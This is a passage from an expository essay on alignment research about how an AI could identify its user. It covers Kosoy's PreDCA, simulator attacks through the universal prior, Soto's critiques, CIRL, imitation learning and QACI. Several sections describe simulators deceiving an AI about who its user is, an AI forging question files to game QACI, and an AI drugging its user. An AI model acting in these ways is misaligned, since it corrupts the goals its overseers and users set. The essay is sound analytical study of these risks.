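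If Ana is late for work and the room is empty, a rule that picks the closest agent still selects somebody, perhaps a night guard two floors down. With a threshold, the AI can conclude that nobody qualifies. But the designers have to choose the threshold in advance, and nobody has yet measured such a loop for a real person. In the invented table, any threshold between 9 and 40 bits would admit Ana and exclude Ben and the dog. It would also admit the earlier AI, so the designers would have to disconnect the network.

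Using a real room lets the designers replace some of the hard philosophy with ordinary precautions. If they can send Ben home for the day, they don't need a theory of why he isn't the user. They need these precautions only at the start, because the test depends on the AI's early history. After that, Ben can talk to the AI as much as he likes without becoming its user.

But the precautions also restrict how an AI can begin. A commercial system that talks to a thousand customers in its first minute has a thousand short loops, none especially tight. To use Kosoy's method, the developers would have to let one person interact privately with the exact program they intend to release before running any automated trials.

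### Influence between programs

Agents in Kosoy's framework are programs, so a loop between Ana and the AI has to be a loop between computations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes causality as a relation in which the results of some computations control whether others run, or on what input. Kosoy treats control over a computation's input as a special case of control over whether it runs. For example, "Ana's program after she reads blue" and "Ana's program after she reads green" are different computations, and the word the AI prints determines which one the universe runs.

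In 2022 Kosoy sketched an exact version of this idea, in which the AI applies the bridge transform twice. To find out what affects Ana, the AI would do the following:

1. Apply the bridge transform to the hypothesis, which gives a set of facts about what the universe computes.
2. Keep only the facts about Ana's program on its various inputs, and drop everything else, including the physical details.
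3. Apply the transform again, treating the remaining facts as though they were the physical world.

The last step checks whether changing some other program's output would change the facts about Ana's program. If the AI had printed "green", Ana would be running a different computation, so the AI affects her. If the calculator on Ben's desk had shown an 8 instead of a 7, Ana's computations would be the same, so the calculator doesn't affect her. To check the other half of the loop, the AI would run the same test on its own program to find what affects it.

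Kosoy and Appel proved a result that supports this construction. If the AI replaces the physical world with the complete set of facts about computations and applies the transform again, it gets back the same facts. So if the AI keeps the facts about every program in step 2, the programs it finds in step 3 are all the ones that are running. Kosoy notes that this makes sense because the second application doesn't add new causes.

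A running program always counts among its own causes, since the facts about it include its output. A user test has to allow for this, because the agent in the tightest loop with the AI is the AI itself. The precursor test would rule out the AI, because nothing the AI does can keep it from having run.

Kosoy saw two natural methods for carrying out step 2 and wasn't sure which to use. Suppose a disk holds an encrypted record of Ana's answer to a question, and nobody has ever run the program that computes the key. The first method uses only what the world alone records about Ana's answer. The file can't be read without the key, so her answer doesn't count as a fact about the world. The second method also fills in the true outputs of all the other programs, including the one that computes the key. The key and the file together determine her answer, so it counts. Kosoy and Appel use an operation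 of the second kind elsewhere, but that doesn't settle which method is right for finding causes. The choice could affect who is in the loop, because a courier who carries only encrypted messages would receive either all of the AI's output or none of it, depending on the method.

The construction also needs a way to measure how strong an influence is, because Kosoy requires the user to be in a tight loop with the AI. One candidate is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Kosoy and Appel use it in their bound for a single program. It can rank people differently than mutual information does.

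Suppose the AI prints a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Ana's faulty screen shows her the wrong digit one time in ten, without any sign that it is wrong. Ben misses the digit four times in ten but otherwise sees it correctly. Ben is closer to the AI by mutual information, with 0.6 bits to Ana's 0.53 or so, but Ana is closer by total variation distance, where she scores 0.8 and he scores 0.6. A real terminal would rarely be this bad, but the designers would have to choose a measure before they could say who the user is in borderline cases.

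The transform gives only one-sided bounds, so it can show that the AI affects Ana but can't show that the AI doesn't affect Ben. The 2023 version requires that no other agent has a loop like Ana's. The designers would presumably have to read this as requiring only that the hypothesis doesn't imply another such loop, and read "never" in the precursor test the same way.

The double application is a 2022 sketch that uses the framework's old definitions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions without the monotonicity requirement, so someone would also have to check that applying the transform twice still gives sensible results with them.

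### A relay between Ana and the AI

In a real room, the AI's symbols pass through an operating system, a graphics driver and a screen before they reach Ana's eyes. Suppose a single relay program receives every symbol and forwards them to Ana, but loses one in ten at random. The relay scores 4 bits, while Ana scores 3.6 because she receives only nine in ten. If the relay lost none, they would tie at 4.

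No relay, however good, could put Ana ahead. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, says that if information about X reaches Z only through Y, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Y can pass on or lose the information it receives about X, but it can't add any. If X is the AI's output, Y is the relay's input and Z is Ana's observations, the relay scores at least as high as Ana.

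The same holds on the way back if Ana's typing and the camera feed also pass through the relay, and the relay's messages reach the AI without errors. The AI then can't learn more about Ana's actions than the relay can transmit. The relay is also faster than Ana. If closeness is the only criterion, she can at best tie with her own equipment, and she ranks below it if it drops any data.

Whether the other tests can rescue her depends on what the relay is.

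In the ordinary case, the relay is a graphics driver, and the agency measure removes it as it would a calculator. Kosoy's design should handle this case as long as the measure works. The measure also has to count Ana as one agent. If it counted her visual system as a separate agent with the goal of recognising what is in front of her, that system would receive the symbols before the rest of her and be at least as close to the AI as she is.

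If the relay is a capable program that the AI wrote, it may pass the agency measure, but the precursor test rules it out. If the AI is metacognitive, the designers need the precursor test even if they let the AI do nothing but print text during its first ten minutes, because it could run another agent as part of its own thinking before it printed anything.

If the relay is an earlier AI that translates or summarises the new AI's output for Ana, it passes all three tests, because it is an agent, could have kept the new AI from existing, and is at least as close to the new AI as Ana is. The designers then need to use a classifier that recognises AIs or remove the relay from the room. A simulator that passes the AI's words to a simulated Ana is in the same position as this relay.

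The relay can even be a person. Suppose Ana is blind, and Ben relays everything between her and the AI by reading the screen aloud and typing her answers. Ben is an agent, a human and a precursor, so none of the tests would remove him, and if he skips a word now and then, he is closer to the AI than Ana is. The AI would then pursue Ben's goals, although he was only there to help. A speech synthesiser would avoid the problem because it isn't an agent, so the choice of user depends on whether a person or a machine reads the screen to Ana.

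Closeness alone is therefore enough to rule out candidates that are far away in time or space, such as the mathematician and the alien civilisation. Ruling out candidates in the same room as the AI also requires the other tests, and sometimes physically keeping those candidates out. The next table applies all of the tests to every candidate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explicitly uses only the tests for agency and a tight early loop, while the precursor test and the classifier come from the 2022 version.

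| Candidate | Is it an agent? | Could it have prevented the AI? | Would the classifier call it human? | Is it in a tight early loop with the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless he joins her at the terminal |
| The dog | Probably | If it ever had the chance | No | Perhaps, if it is in the room |
| The earlier AI | Yes | Yes | No, if the classifier recognises AIs | Yes, if it is connected at the start |
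| The mathematician | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| The sub-agent | Yes | No | No, if the classifier recognises AIs | Only if the AI creates it at the very start |
| The simulator | Yes | Yes, in hypotheses that include it | Not if it differs enough from a human | Possibly |
| A distant alien civilisation | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| The graphics driver | No | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| The AI itself | Yes | No | No | Yes |

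## When the test finds the wrong agent, several or none

The AI applies the user test separately under each hypothesis in its prior, so it can identify the user correctly under one and wrongly under another. It may find two users, no user, or a single "user" that is really two agents. It may also find someone simulators have put there on purpose.

### Two users, or an empty room

Discarding a hypothesis with several users or none means setting its weight P(h) to zero. This does harm if the hypothesis is true, but usually it does none. In most of the universes the AI can consider, nobody ever used the AI, so there is no one for it to serve.

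Suppose Ben joins Ana on Monday morning and types every second question. Both then have a tight early loop with the AI, so the test discards the true hypothesis and similar ones. The AI keeps working by comparing policies under the remaining hypotheses, all of which contain exactly one user. Only their relative weights matter, so a hypothesis that started with a billionth of the total weight can end up deciding what the AI does. That hypothesis might be that Ben is a mannequin that plays recordings. An AI that understood the situation would look after Ben because Ana is fond of him, but this one would conclude that there is nobody to look after.

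More evidence can't restore the true hypothesis, because its weight is zero. The damage depends on how much the AI has to get wrong to conclude that there is only one user. If the threshold is 40 bits and Ben reached 41, the AI can believe that he missed one more symbol than he did and be right about everything else. But if he read and answered all morning, only strange hypotheses are left.

The problem is worse when nobody is using the AI. Suppose Ana is ill on Monday and nobody takes her place. Hypotheses that put her at the terminal conflict with the camera footage, which shows an empty chair. But in some hypotheses, a simulator reads the AI's output and adjusts the AI's inputs in response. These hypotheses have exactly one user, the simulator, and are consistent with the empty chair. If the AI discarded the true hypothesis because it has no user, it would give more influence to the simulator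 hypotheses, which its designers fear most.

People in the building could easily notice both mistakes, since they would know who was in the room. Correcting them is harder. If the AI's life begins when its program first runs, restarting it doesn't give it a new early history. An alarm might help, such as one that stops the AI when it discards the hypotheses that best fit its evidence. But Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that her framework doesn't really have a rule for updating on evidence, so an agent generally has no well-defined beliefs after seeing evidence. The designers would first have to define what the alarm measures.

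A 2025 change to the framework should make it easier to count users. The original bridge transform can't rule out any program, so strictly speaking the AI would have to discard every hypothesis, because each allows for extra users. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduces a "conservative" transform that keeps, roughly, only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more than it has to. In the earlier example, a lamp shows program A's output of 1 and nothing depends on program B. The old transform allowed both the set {10, 11}, in which only A runs, and the set {11}, in which B runs too. The new one keeps only {10, 11}. An AI using it could perhaps conclude that a universe runs Ana's program and no second user's.

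For the new transform, the post also proves a counterpart of Kosoy and Appel's result about applying the transform twice. It doesn't cover the case where the AI keeps only the facts about Ana.

### The fly in the room

Kosoy compares the risk of imitating a blend of the user and another agent to the film *The Fly*, in which a teleportation machine combines a scientist with a fly he hadn't noticed in the chamber with him.

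It seems the AI could end up serving a blend of users in at least two ways, even though it discards hypotheses with two users.

First, the AI could mistake two agents for one. A single program could take in everything Ana and Ben observe and return everything either of them does. The universe runs this program whenever it runs the two of them, and its agency score should be roughly the sum of theirs. Ana's invented score in the earlier table was 950,000 bits. Suppose Ben scores the same, and the designers set the threshold at 1.2 million. Neither qualifies alone, but the pair scores about 1.9 million. If both are at the terminal, the AI identifies them as a single user with both Ana's goals and Ben's.

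Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. Ana now qualifies, but so does the combination of Ana and the fly on the wall. The test for closeness can't distinguish them, because the combination receives everything Ana receives. The designers would need another rule to select the smallest agent that qualifies, without selecting a part of Ana's brain over the whole of her.

Second, the AI could find one user under each hypothesis but different users under different hypotheses. If the user is Ana under most hypotheses and the dog under the rest, the AI keeps all the hypotheses, and its summed utility is a blend of Ana's and the dog's.

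If an AI served a combination of Ana and a fly, Ana might notice because it left fruit out to rot. A combination of Ana and Ben would be much harder to notice, because most of what the AI did would still please Ana, and she might attribute the rest to its better judgement. The designers can exclude Ben and the dog by keeping them out of the room, but nobody has made the measurement needed to set the threshold.

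### A different user in each hypothesis

The simple version of COSI adds up the utility of each hypothesis's own user, which can leave every possible user worse off than necessary.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Ana is the user in one and Ben is the user in the other, and both people exist in both. The AI will later find out which hypothesis is true, so its policy can specify a different action for each case. In either case, it can devote itself to the user, who then gets 10 while the other person gets nothing, or it can share its efforts, so that the user gets 9 and the other person gets 6. Before seeing any evidence, Ana and Ben also consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

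| Policy | Score under the simple rule | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devote itself to the user in both cases | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Share only if Ana is the user | 9.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Share only if Ben is the user | 9.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Share in both cases | 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The simple rule picks the first policy, although Ana and Ben would both prefer the last. Kosoy's alternative is Nash bargaining, with the simple rule's choice as the fallback. Here the fallback gives each of them 5. Sharing in both cases is the only policy that leaves both of them better off, by 2.5 each, so the AI shares. This is a small case of acausal trade, because each possible user gives something up in the case where they are the user in return for something in the case where they are not.

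The deal works because Ana also cares about what happens if Ben turns out to be the user. If each of them cared only about the case in which they were the user, bargaining would change nothing, because the simple rule already picks a policy that can't be changed to make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

Bargaining also does little to limit the influence of a wrongly identified user. In an earlier example, the simple rule gave Ana 8 and a simulator 50, when it could have given her 10 and the simulator nothing. That result becomes the fallback, and Nash bargaining never leaves a party worse off than the fallback. Ana can't recover her 2 points unless the simulator gains too. Ordinary Nash bargaining also treats all parties equally, so a simulator from a very unlikely hypothesis could have as much say over further gains as Ana. Kosoy describes the bargaining only briefly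 and doesn't specify whether it should use the hypotheses' weights.

Ana would have trouble noticing any of this. The AI would still help her, though somewhat less than it could have, and she couldn't know what a better one would have done.

### Simulators who plant a user

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that agents inside an AI's hypotheses might try to influence it deliberately. His argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. It considers every program that could have produced the AI's observations, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with further examples. In outline, it goes as follows:

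1. Some very short programs compute whole universes, and in a few of these universes a civilisation arises and lasts for an immense time.
2. The civilisation discovers that its physics is a very short program. It suspects that it exists inside somebody's calculation of the universal prior.
3. It works out which AIs might rely on such a calculation for important decisions, and what they observe.
4. It arranges its own universe so that the program's output matches one AI's observations, up to a moment when a different prediction would serve its purposes.

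Christiano later retold this as a story, in the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. In the story, the civilisation's physics is a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with only 22 states. The civilisation can't see which part of its universe the program outputs, so it tries many channels. It runs extreme high-energy experiments, builds enormous structures and sets up vast numbers of cameras. It never learns whether any of this works. But trying takes few resources, and even a civilisation with only a 1 percent chance of trying loses just 7 bits.

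Nobody has to live in a simulation for this to matter, because the AI only has to give the hypothesis enough weight. An example with invented lengths shows how that could happen:

| Part of the description, in bits | True hypothesis | Simulators' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | 500 | 450 |
| Where in the universe to read off the AI's observations | 200 | 60 |
| That the civilisation tries this, and picks this AI | 0 | 47 |
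| Total | 700 | 557 |

The simulators' hypothesis is 143 bits shorter, so it gets about 10⁴³ times the weight of the true hypothesis. Its main advantage is in the second row. The true hypothesis has to include the location of one particular camera on one particular planet, whereas the simulators can put their message somewhere easy to describe.

A critic in the same discussion disputed that advantage. If the civilisation can't observe the output rule, it has to guess, and intelligence doesn't improve a guess about something that leaves no evidence. In the critic's example, the rule has 80 parts with three possible settings each, so the chance of guessing it is 1 in 3⁸⁰, equivalent to about 127 bits. Christiano accepted this limit on guessing, but argued that none of those 3⁸⁰ rules reads from a camera on Earth either, and that adding one that does would make the program much longer. The civilisation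 can also ignore rules it has no hope of influencing and target many of the others at once. He conceded that an ordinary camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when less is happening in the world. He still thought the simulators would win by a huge margin, but neither side calculated the two lengths.

The argument remains disputed. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A reply to the post agrees that the simulators need a more efficient algorithm than the AI that considers them, but says that such gaps are common. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes becoming somewhat more worried about an attack by simulators. The earlier view was that there was no real attack, because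 if a sound method of reasoning concludes that simulators may interfere, people should take that seriously too. A commenter on the same post suspects that the problem is less about what an AI should believe than about how it should act, since an AI could think it may be in a simulation and still refuse to do what the simulators want.

Refusing is harder for an AI that doesn't yet know whose goals to pursue. The simulators only need to deceive COSI about who its user is. They could read its output themselves and so compete with Ana to be identified as the user, or they could put a puppet at the terminal that behaves like Ana but has their goals. Kosoy conceded in 2022 that this could happen.

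People watching the AI would be unlikely to notice in time, because a well-made hypothesis of this kind makes the same predictions as the true one until a moment chosen by the simulators. The designers can't just tell the AI to ignore simulations either, because they would need a formal definition of which universes count as simulated. PreDCA's classifier was meant to catch such hypotheses, but the 2023 version relies on a different argument.

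### Whether Ana would believe it too

The first part of Kosoy's answer is to remove the AI's special position in its own hypotheses. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates the problem with a Cartesian agent, whose hypotheses can refer to its camera's pixels in very few bits. The agent therefore gives far too much credence to the idea that a constant of nature will double if all those pixels turn the same colour. A physicalist agent has to describe the pixels in terms of fundamental physics, which takes many bits.

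A physicalist hypothesis also describes a universe without specifying whose camera the AI looks through. If that removes the second row of the table, the true hypothesis takes 500 bits and the simulators' takes 497, so the simulators' advantage falls from a factor of about 10⁴³ to a factor of 8. With other invented numbers the advantage would disappear, but simulators whose universe has simpler laws than ours could still have one.

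The second part is Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which says that physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will converge to similar beliefs.

Simulators have much more reason to simulate a powerful AI than Ana. If the AI and Ana each treated their own viewpoint as special, the AI might think it likely that it was in a simulation while Ana did not. But the AI watches Ana closely, so simulators who want to fool it have to run her program to show it an Ana who answers whatever it asks. In Kosoy's framework, Ana exists wherever her program runs, so she should think it about as likely as the AI does that she is in that simulation.

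If the conjecture is right, the AI will end up with hypotheses that Ana would also accept if she reasoned as well as it does. Those hypotheses would all contain her, in a close loop with the AI. She might still be wrong about the simulators, but Kosoy's criterion only requires the AI to serve Ana according to her own beliefs, improved by whatever evidence the AI adds.

The conditions are demanding, and an actual user may not meet all of them:

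- Kosoy's 2022 version asks for a connection so tight that each agent can see what the other sees. In the first ten minutes, the AI and Ana may come close to this. After the AI has read more than Ana could in a lifetime, it is harder to claim that they share most of their evidence, and the AI is useful partly because it knows more than she does.
- Nobody knows Ana's prior. Kosoy hopes that it differs from the AI's only about as much as two programming languages differ. If every mistake were reversible, evidence would eventually make up for the difference. Since some mistakes are permanent, the starting point matters, and Kosoy says the AI may have to make more use of the prior it infers from Ana.
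- In 2022 Kosoy thought the two agents might also need similar utility functions. This could make the argument circular, because the AI gets its utility function from Ana only if it has identified her correctly. The 2023 statement leaves this condition out.
- Ana has to be a physicalist agent herself, not a Cartesian one.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. Since the framework has no general rule for updating, even "converge to similar beliefs" needs a definition. Kosoy suggests one based on how the agents behave.

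### Soto's objections

Martín Soto, who wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA in 2022, asked Kosoy whether simulators could do better than Ana on the test. They could read each symbol before the simulated Ana did, perhaps by slowing the simulation down, and so have a tighter loop with the AI than she has. Kosoy replied that if the test used a threshold for closeness, the AI would find both Ana and the simulator and discard the hypothesis.

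Soto then suggested that the simulators could push Ana outside the threshold. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI sees, or the AI's observations will refute it, so it has to compute how Ana and the AI respond to each other. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail of its surroundings, so the simulators could add tiny delays where it can't check, such as inside Ana's brain. Kosoy replied that a slightly slower Ana would still be within the threshold. This seems right if the designers leave some slack, but more slack also makes it easier for Ben or the dog to qualify.

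Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that takes little computation. The camera captures only part of what Ana does, so simulators might need only a crude Ana who produces the right words and gestures. The AI might not recognise this crude version as an agent. It would then find only one user, the simulator, and keep the hypothesis. The agreement argument would also fail, because the real Ana wouldn't regard the crude version as herself and so wouldn't expect to be in that simulation.

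Kosoy doubts that a crude simulation of Ana could fool the AI for long. The deception only works if the AI can't tell the simulation from reality, and the more freely Ana and the AI talk, the more of her the simulators have to compute. If that isn't enough protection, the AI could accept crude simulations of people as candidate users. Kosoy also thinks that anything able to pass for Ana may have to be an agent with similar goals, in which case no fix would be needed. But if the AI accepts crude simulations, it may also have to decide whether a chatbot trained on Ana's emails is a second Ana.

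Soto also objected that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which isn't the same as finding the programs that run. Suppose one program searches a mathematical theory for contradictions. A second simulates a person who receives an electric shock if such a search finds one, and outputs whether the person screams. The two programs always give the same answer, so the AI might conclude that a person exists even when only the search runs. Kosoy replied that simulating a person involves many other computations, such as everything the person says and does along the way. If only the search runs, the universe contains no information about those, so the transform won't find a person.

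Soto also worried that even an AI that identified the right user might permanently build the quirks of one person and one civilisation into the future. Kosoy doesn't consider this a meaningful concern. She thinks the AI should serve the user's current preferences, which may include leaving later generations room to decide.

His broadest objection was that there are too many possible hypotheses, and too many ways to attack through them, for any human-designed procedure to filter out all the bad ones. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols are secure against every attack if certain assumptions hold, so a large number of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. But cryptographers start from an exact definition of what an attacker can do, while Kosoy's arguments are still informal, though she hopes to turn them into a theorem.

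Soto also pointed out that the source of the error may lie outside the hypotheses. A real AI can't consider every hypothesis, so it needs a procedure for finding and revising good ones. That procedure might come to contain an optimiser, a process that pursues a goal of its own. The optimiser could lead the AI to a hypothesis that correctly identifies Ana as the user but gets her slightly wrong, in a way that changes the AI's behaviour. The user test would succeed, and a filter that looks for malign agents inside hypotheses would find none.

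Kosoy gave three replies. First, the AI would use a learning algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least had good reason to conjecture, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than improvised shortcuts. Second, she would treat a computation's attack on the machine it runs on as a side effect of running programs. Under the AI's prior, such side effects would be rare but possible, and engineers would harden the hardware. Third, she hopes an agreement theorem will rule out every undesirable hypothesis, including the subtly wrong ones.

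Soto answered that he had underestimated how much the proposal depends on mathematical guarantees. Another reader objected that Kosoy was assuming the hardest part, an ideal theory of learning, and solving only what was left. Soto agreed that the solution was underwhelming as it stood, because its central piece was missing.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes efficient algorithms that are guaranteed to learn to act almost optimally in some simple settings, such as worlds with a small number of possible states. These settings are too simple to model the real world, and the guarantees hold only if no mistake is irreversible. An AI that serves the wrong user may well make irreversible mistakes, so COSI needs guarantees that cover them.

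## Other ways to tell an AI whom to copy

COSI has to infer who its user is from cause and effect. Designers could instead specify one person in the set-up, identify the user by something she wrote, or have the AI answer to whoever holds a certain role. None of these methods needs an agency measure or a test for precursors, but they can all pick the wrong person too.

### Wiring one person in

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, also called an assistance game, with two players, a human and a robot. Before play starts, a number θ is drawn at random to determine what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The players watch each other act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ and the result. The robot therefore does best by learning what the human wants and helping her get it. If it sees Ana make coffee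 every morning, it should bring her coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

The rules of the game specify who the human is, so the robot doesn't have to test anybody. The dog, the mathematician and the alien civilisation aren't players, so their wishes count only as far as Ana cares about them. The robot also gains nothing by changing Ana, because θ was set at random before the robot did anything. If the robot drugs her into wanting a blank wall, her θ stays the same. COSI needs a cut-off date to get the same result.

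Ana also knows that she is the user, so she can act in ways that teach the robot her preferences. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose Ana values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior information about her preferences would infer a fairly strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. COSI's user cannot teach in this way because of the cut-off date, although her policy does include how she would explain herself if somebody asked.

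The game doesn't cover how the robot identifies Ana as "the human". A real robot receives signals from a joystick or keyboard, and its software labels them as the human's actions. Suppose Ana's θ is 0.9, so she much prefers paperclips, but Ben, who likes staples, has picked up the joystick. The robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 9 to Ana, when it could have made paperclips worth 81. If the robot has no hypothesis in which the signals come from somebody else, more signals from Ben only make it more confident that the human prefers staples. The designers could add such a hypothesis, but the robot would have to tell Ana from Ben, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

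### Copying a demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an AI that copies what a person does without inferring her goals. It aims only to act as she would, so it isn't a superimitator. It learns while it acts, and at any step it can ask the person, whom they call the demonstrator, to choose the action. It works as follows:

1. The AI keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator. It weights them by how well they predicted what she did when it asked.
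2. It trusts the models with the most weight. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. For each possible action, the AI finds the lowest probability that any trusted model gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. Those probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The AI uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator.

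Suppose Ana approves invoices, and the AI trusts two models of her. One gives a 70 percent chance that she approves the next invoice and a 30 percent chance that she rejects it. The other gives each a 50 percent chance. The AI then has a 50 percent chance of approving the invoice, a 30 percent chance of rejecting it and a 20 percent chance of asking Ana.

As long as the correct model is among the trusted ones, the AI is never more likely to choose an action by itself than Ana is to choose it. If she would never seize the terminal, the AI won't either. An AI designed to look for the best way to reach a goal lacks this protection.

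The main guarantee covers events that would have been extremely unlikely over the AI's whole life if the demonstrator had acted throughout. It puts an upper limit on how likely such an event becomes when the AI acts instead, and the limit falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. Meanwhile, the AI asks less and less often. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed the world could be reset after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues don't assume this, so their result covers irreversible mistakes, unlike the learning guarantees that Kosoy can draw on so far.

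The result needs three conditions. The list has to include the true demonstrator, the designers have to set α well below the starting weight w of her model, and an action has to have the same effect whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. They also have no general method for estimating w.

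One test of the design used an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The AI had about half a million models of the agent and ran for 32,768 steps. A client wanted a recommendation in roughly 12,300 of those steps. Over 20 runs, the AI asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

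The proof promises much less than the test delivered. If p is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the theorem says:

expected sum of p³ over all steps ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The test used 17 actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If every model started with equal weight, the right-hand side was about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Even an AI that asked at every step would bring the left-hand side to only 32,768, so the theorem places no useful limit on a run of that length. The bound on unlikely events contains the same huge factor. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

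In the theorems, the demonstrator is whatever answers the AI's requests, and its behaviour can change over time in any way. If Ana answers until Tuesday and Ben then replaces her, the demonstrator is "Ana until Tuesday, then Ben". The AI's guarantee applies to the two of them in sequence, not to Ana alone. Even that guarantee might not hold at all if simpler models start with more weight. The model of Ana followed by Ben would then start with less weight than a model of Ana alone, and an α that the designers chose with only Ana in mind may be too large for it.

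The AI never stops learning, so the designers would have to keep other people away from the controls for as long as it runs. With COSI, they would need a controlled room only at the start.

### Finding the author of a record

A record that only Ana could have produced identifies her even after she has left the room. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses this idea to define a goal for an AI. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would find the right values, instead of the values themselves. In Christiano's version, the process is a mathematical model of one person in an imaginary environment with powerful computers and plenty of time. The AI's utility function is whatever that person eventually settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as "the number of primes below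 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". The definition is precise even though nobody can work out the answer, and an AI might still be able to estimate it.

To get a model of Ana, the designers could put her in a closed room, record everything that goes in and everything she sends out, and take the simplest program that reproduces the record. They don't have to define an agent or a human. A model of Ben would fail to match the record within a sentence or two, since he would have replied differently, and a model of the dog would fail even sooner.

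However, Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the simplest program may not be a model of Ana. Suppose the laws of physics take 500 bits to describe, the place where Ana's messages leave the room takes 200, and a separate model of her brain takes 10 trillion. The shortest program that reproduces her record then computes the whole universe and reads off the messages leaving the room. This program doesn't separate Ana from everything else, and it has no obvious place to insert a new question for her.

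An agent with far greater resources could also simulate the room, change Ana's surroundings without her noticing and so control the record. Simulators pose the same danger to COSI. Recording Ana for longer doesn't help, because the universe and a careful simulator both reproduce everything she has written so far. Christiano valued indirect normativity as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

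### The question-answer interval

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) accepts that the simplest model is the whole universe, and looks for the record inside it. PreDCA partly inspired the idea. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set out the mathematics. The procedure in the real world is short:

1. A computer generates a long random file, the "question", and sends it to Ana.
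2. Ana spends a day with it and saves an answer.
3. Only then does the AI begin to act. Its goal depends on what Ana would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.

Her answer to that request could include a further question, which the AI would put to another imagined Ana with another day to think. A long chain of such days could replace the centuries of reflection in indirect normativity. The AI does best when it estimates these days well, but it doesn't have to simulate any of them exactly.

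The random file identifies the place, because a particular string of a million random bits will almost certainly never occur anywhere else by chance. The real interval also ends before the AI begins to act, so the AI can't improve its score by drugging Ana.

But QACI locates a stretch of time at a computer, not a person. If Ben opens the file, his answers set the goal. If Ana has an AI assistant draft her answer, the assistant's leanings also shape the goal. Both outcomes fit the definition, which includes whatever happens between the question and the answer. So the designers have to control what happens in the room here too, though only for a day.

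The hard part is finding the file in a model of the universe, because the model describes particles, not files. Leake and Persson use pairs of functions. The first function splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the second replaces the file with another of the same length. A pair works only if the first function finds the exact file and the second can insert any other file of that length without changing anything else.

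Many absurd pairs pass that test. One could read a million bits from the atoms of a pebble and combine them with a built-in key, chosen so that the result is Ana's file. It could also write new files into the pebble. Its long description counts against it, because the key is as long as the file. The formula therefore gives more weight to pairs that are simple, that are fast, and that insert a new file without changing much of the world's past.

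Even a correct search will find several copies of the question, for instance one on Ana's screen and one on a backup server. Changing the backup doesn't affect what she reads. Leake and Persson therefore require each answer to carry a signature, a tag computed from the answer and the question. If only the backup changed, Ana would still answer the original question, so her signature wouldn't match the new question and her answer wouldn't count.

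Another step in the formula may weaken that filter. For each place where the question might be, Leake and Persson scale the results up to a total of 1, so that a correct location doesn't lose weight because its answer is hard to find. At the backup server, the only "answers" with matching signatures would be accidents or the products of contrived functions, and the scaling could raise them from almost no weight to full weight. Leake and Persson also hope to find a definition that stops a function from inventing answers by computing the signature itself.

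*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that a function for extracting the file would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the working functions will produce a signal strong enough to outweigh the noise, but nobody has calculated whether they would.

Someone could also plant false copies on purpose. Once the AI is running, it could fill the future with question files that are easier to find than Ana's. Leake and Persson try to prevent this with two reference records, one made before the question and one made after it but before the AI starts. The second record has to lie in the question's future, and the search gives priority to the nearest moments in time, so the AI's forgeries should come too late. The records protect much less against a simulator, which can run the whole scene in the right order anywhere.

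### Answering to a role

Assistants in use today take instructions from whoever holds a role, rather than looking for a particular person. Anyone who can send messages in the user's part of a conversation is treated as the user.

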